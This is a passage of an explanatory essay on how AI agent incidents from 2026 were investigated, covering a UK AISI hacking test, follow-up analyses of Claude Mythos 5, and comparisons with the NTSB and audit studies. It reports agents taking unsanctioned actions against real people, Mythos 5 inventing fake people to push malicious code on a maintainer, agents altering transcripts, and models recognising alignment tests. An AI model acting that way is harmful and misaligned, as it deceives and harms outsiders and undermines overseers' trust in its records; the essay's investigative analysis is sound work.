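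A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the team "way too small" and the scope far too narrow. The commenter objected that the investigators could cover only July 7 to 13, and could not ask whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern or how it arose. The complaint about dates is slightly overstated, since the official period began in June, but virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

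What the inquiry excluded matters more than the size of its team for understanding how organizations diagnose failures. Three specialists in model behavior examined what the agents did. Their inquiry did not cover OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let a suspicious test continue, though it happened during the period under review. OpenAI reported on its own staff, and no outsider has checked its account of the warnings it missed.

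The investigators acknowledge other limits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data left out a small fraction of the agents' communications, and agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts in small ways. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, while the investigators' private report had more than a hundred. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

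They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and editing. Insiders wouldn't feel this pressure in the same way. The investigators stand by their findings, but anyone who needs to be invited back isn't fully independent, even if they aren't paid.

### A test with deliberate internet access

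In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, agents used a route to the internet that was not supposed to exist, so both companies could point to an operational fault. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could not be explained this way, because staff had deliberately connected the test to the internet to give the models the resources of a real attacker. They had also switched off the developers' filters.

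UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

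Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If both models faced a similar mix of tasks, the open connection can't explain the difference, because both had it.

AISI's own choices may also have contributed. It had set up some prompts wrongly, which made the exercise appear to the agent to have no solution within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the necessary instructions, so the faulty prompts explain only part of the problem. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. It also admits that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters.

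Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, adds that AISI's rules forbade certain hacking methods, and that Mythos 5 followed those rules until its first attempts failed. The model therefore had some limits, but apparently none that clearly covered what it did next.

AISI ran the test but did not develop the model. Both AISI and Irregular were candid about their own mistakes, but only AISI went on to study the model's behavior.

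According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI also changed the test. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the exercises. It was able to resume most of its testing by October 1.

### Two analyses of Mythos 5

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behavior on October 23. For their analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues used compaction, a common feature of harnesses. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary.

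The researchers stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue in a simulation. They made up to 16 edits at a time, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack was off limits and would hurt someone. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

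Mythos 5's arguments were also one-sided. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer must be an AI agent, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 used these invalid arguments more than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

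Anthropic also puts much of the fault in the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty". The two groups explain the model's persistence somewhat differently. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's alignment training carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. Anthropic's hypothesis, which Deutscher quotes, is "momentum", meaning that the model infers from its summaries and earlier actions that somebody has approved its plan.

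The momentum hypothesis involves the harness as well as the model. A summary that records a plan but leaves out the doubts about it could make the plan look settled. If so, neither the model nor the harness alone would be the cause, and better summaries might weaken the habit without retraining.

Both organizations accept that the test contributed to the incident. In August, Anthropic had attributed this incident and its own to both the models and a failure of operational security. UK AISI goes further in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), arguing that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves. Neither organization treats the open connection as an excuse for Mythos 5's behavior.

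Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behavior was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
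| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate doesn't always indicate restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it identified practical obstacles. An easier target or a more capable version might have changed the result.

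XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies a disagreement about why the newer Claude models behave better. In September, Anthropic suggested that better training had reduced biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models are also much more likely to suspect that their alignment is being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. The researchers can't tell from these results whether the models have improved or have become better at recognizing the test.

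Here the outsiders cast doubt on a conclusion that suited the developer. They also had full access to the reasoning of a rival's models with the filters off, which a developer would struggle to get, so they could show that the problem extended beyond one company. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it judged them to be real.

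The outsiders had no information about how any of the models were trained, so they couldn't test their explanation. AISI and Anthropic also worked closely and discussed their findings as they went, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that worked independently.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR broader terms than OpenAI did. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced on September 9, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents. It can also question employees, and Anthropic will let them share confidential information. The inquiry was to run for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic intends to extend it for as long as METR thinks necessary.

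METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from it, or a review of the AISI incident, for which the institute is sharing its transcripts.

The permission to question employees could be especially valuable because interviews could establish who wrote Anthropic's July account, what other teams believed at the time and whether anyone objected to the wording. Those answers would be much better evidence about team structure than the headings on two published documents.

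The Decoder reports that METR also wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of incidents in which agents clearly violate the intentions of developers or users, and to arrange deeper investigations of the most serious ones. A central question would be what "motives" drove the agent. That question is sensible, but it focuses the investigation on the model. An investigator who concentrated on motives might learn a great deal about the agents at OpenAI without learning what instructions its on-call staff had received.

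### How air accident investigators gain independence

Aviation has a more established outside investigator, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress created in 1967 within the Department of Transportation. In 1974, Congress made the board fully independent because the board might have to criticize the department. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The board can't write regulations or fine anyone, so it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend.

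Its investigators have legal authority to enter an accident site uninvited, take the wreckage and flight recorders, and subpoena records and witnesses.

The board still needs the companies' knowledge, which it gets through its party system. The manufacturer, the airline and the unions can supply technical experts, who help establish the facts under the direction of an NTSB investigator. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The parties may submit their own conclusions, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives the companies less reason to dispute their wording.

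| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | NTSB after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Invitation | Agreement | Federal law |
| Scope | Seven questions, within dates that OpenAI set | Four incidents, with access to other transcripts | The board decides |
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable | Often a year or more |
| Company's staff | Answered questions and collected data | May share confidential information | Help establish facts but not the official analysis |

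One crash shows why the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does the analysis itself. In September 1994, a USAir Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. Boeing argued that a pilot could plausibly have pushed a rudder pedal and held it down, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder system. Each blamed what the other side was responsible for, and separate teams in an AI company might do the same. After four and a half years, the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve had most likely made the rudder move in the opposite direction from the pilot's command.

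The board had already investigated a similar 737 crash from 1991. Although it was independent, it did not find the cause the first time, when it had less evidence. It revised that report only in 2001.

### Does independence improve accuracy?

Research on the NTSB deals more with how the board works than with how often it is right. In a study published in 2000, Cynthia Lebow and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reviewed its aviation investigations. They warned that the board was overstretched and that companies taking part in investigations had a conflict of interest when they expected lawsuits. They advised the board to use independent experts more. So the NTSB, the usual model for an AI investigation board, relies heavily on the companies it investigates.

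An experiment in India gives stronger evidence, though it concerns pollution audits rather than accidents. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid the outside auditors who measured their emissions. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then reduced their pollution.

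Outside auditors were often wrong when the factory chose and paid them. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment mattered compared with the rechecking. A second person can also check an emission reading by measuring again, but can't check a judgment about a model's motives that way. Nobody seems to have given the same accidents to in-house and independent investigators and compared their diagnoses with a known cause.

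A case from cybersecurity is closer to the AI incidents. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, partly on the model of the NTSB. The board examined a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, in which attackers used one of the company's signing keys. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how they got the key. It later acknowledged to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. The board never learned how the attackers got the key either, but it got Microsoft to withdraw an explanation the company couldn't support. It also criticized Microsoft's security culture, which the company's technical explanation had not covered.

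That board had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. Unlike the NTSB, the board had no statute guaranteeing its existence.

### A board for AI incidents

An AI equivalent could combine METR's proposed logs with an investigator that has a legal right to the evidence. The developer would still have to act first. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the developer can reach the technical evidence fastest but also has strong incentives to settle on a conclusion too soon. The essay suggests that internal investigators begin by asking whether the model produced a new and working exploit, whether it evaded monitoring, and whether any outside user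 received usable information from it. Answering these questions doesn't require deciding which layer failed, so the developer could contain the harm, preserve the records, and leave that decision to people with more time and less at stake.

Outside investigators need transcripts because public accounts usually leave out the chain of thought and the record of what an agent did, but developers can object that transcripts contain trade secrets. Aviation has a workable compromise for cockpit voice recordings. NTSB investigators can hear them, and the board can publish a transcript of the relevant parts but can't release the recordings. AISI and Anthropic reached a similar arrangement. A few researchers at each organization analyzed unredacted transcripts and a larger group saw redacted ones, so readers still have to trust the few who saw the unredacted versions.

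Expertise is harder to arrange. METR helped investigate OpenAI's breach, has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and is due to review AISI's. If METR tends to miss certain kinds of causes, all three reviews could miss them. A board would also need experts in networks, training, management and interpreting a model's reasoning. Many such experts work for the developers, and one who hopes to return to a developer might be as cautious as an investigator who hopes to be invited back.

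A board would also depend on developers for the means to investigate. The NTSB can take wreckage to its own hangar, but an unreleased model normally runs only on its developer's computers, and re-running it requires the company's software and a lot of computing power. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI for all these resources. A law could require developers to provide them, along with access to staff and training records. Since the threat of fines can discourage people from reporting, there is a good case for keeping the board separate from the regulator, as aviation does.
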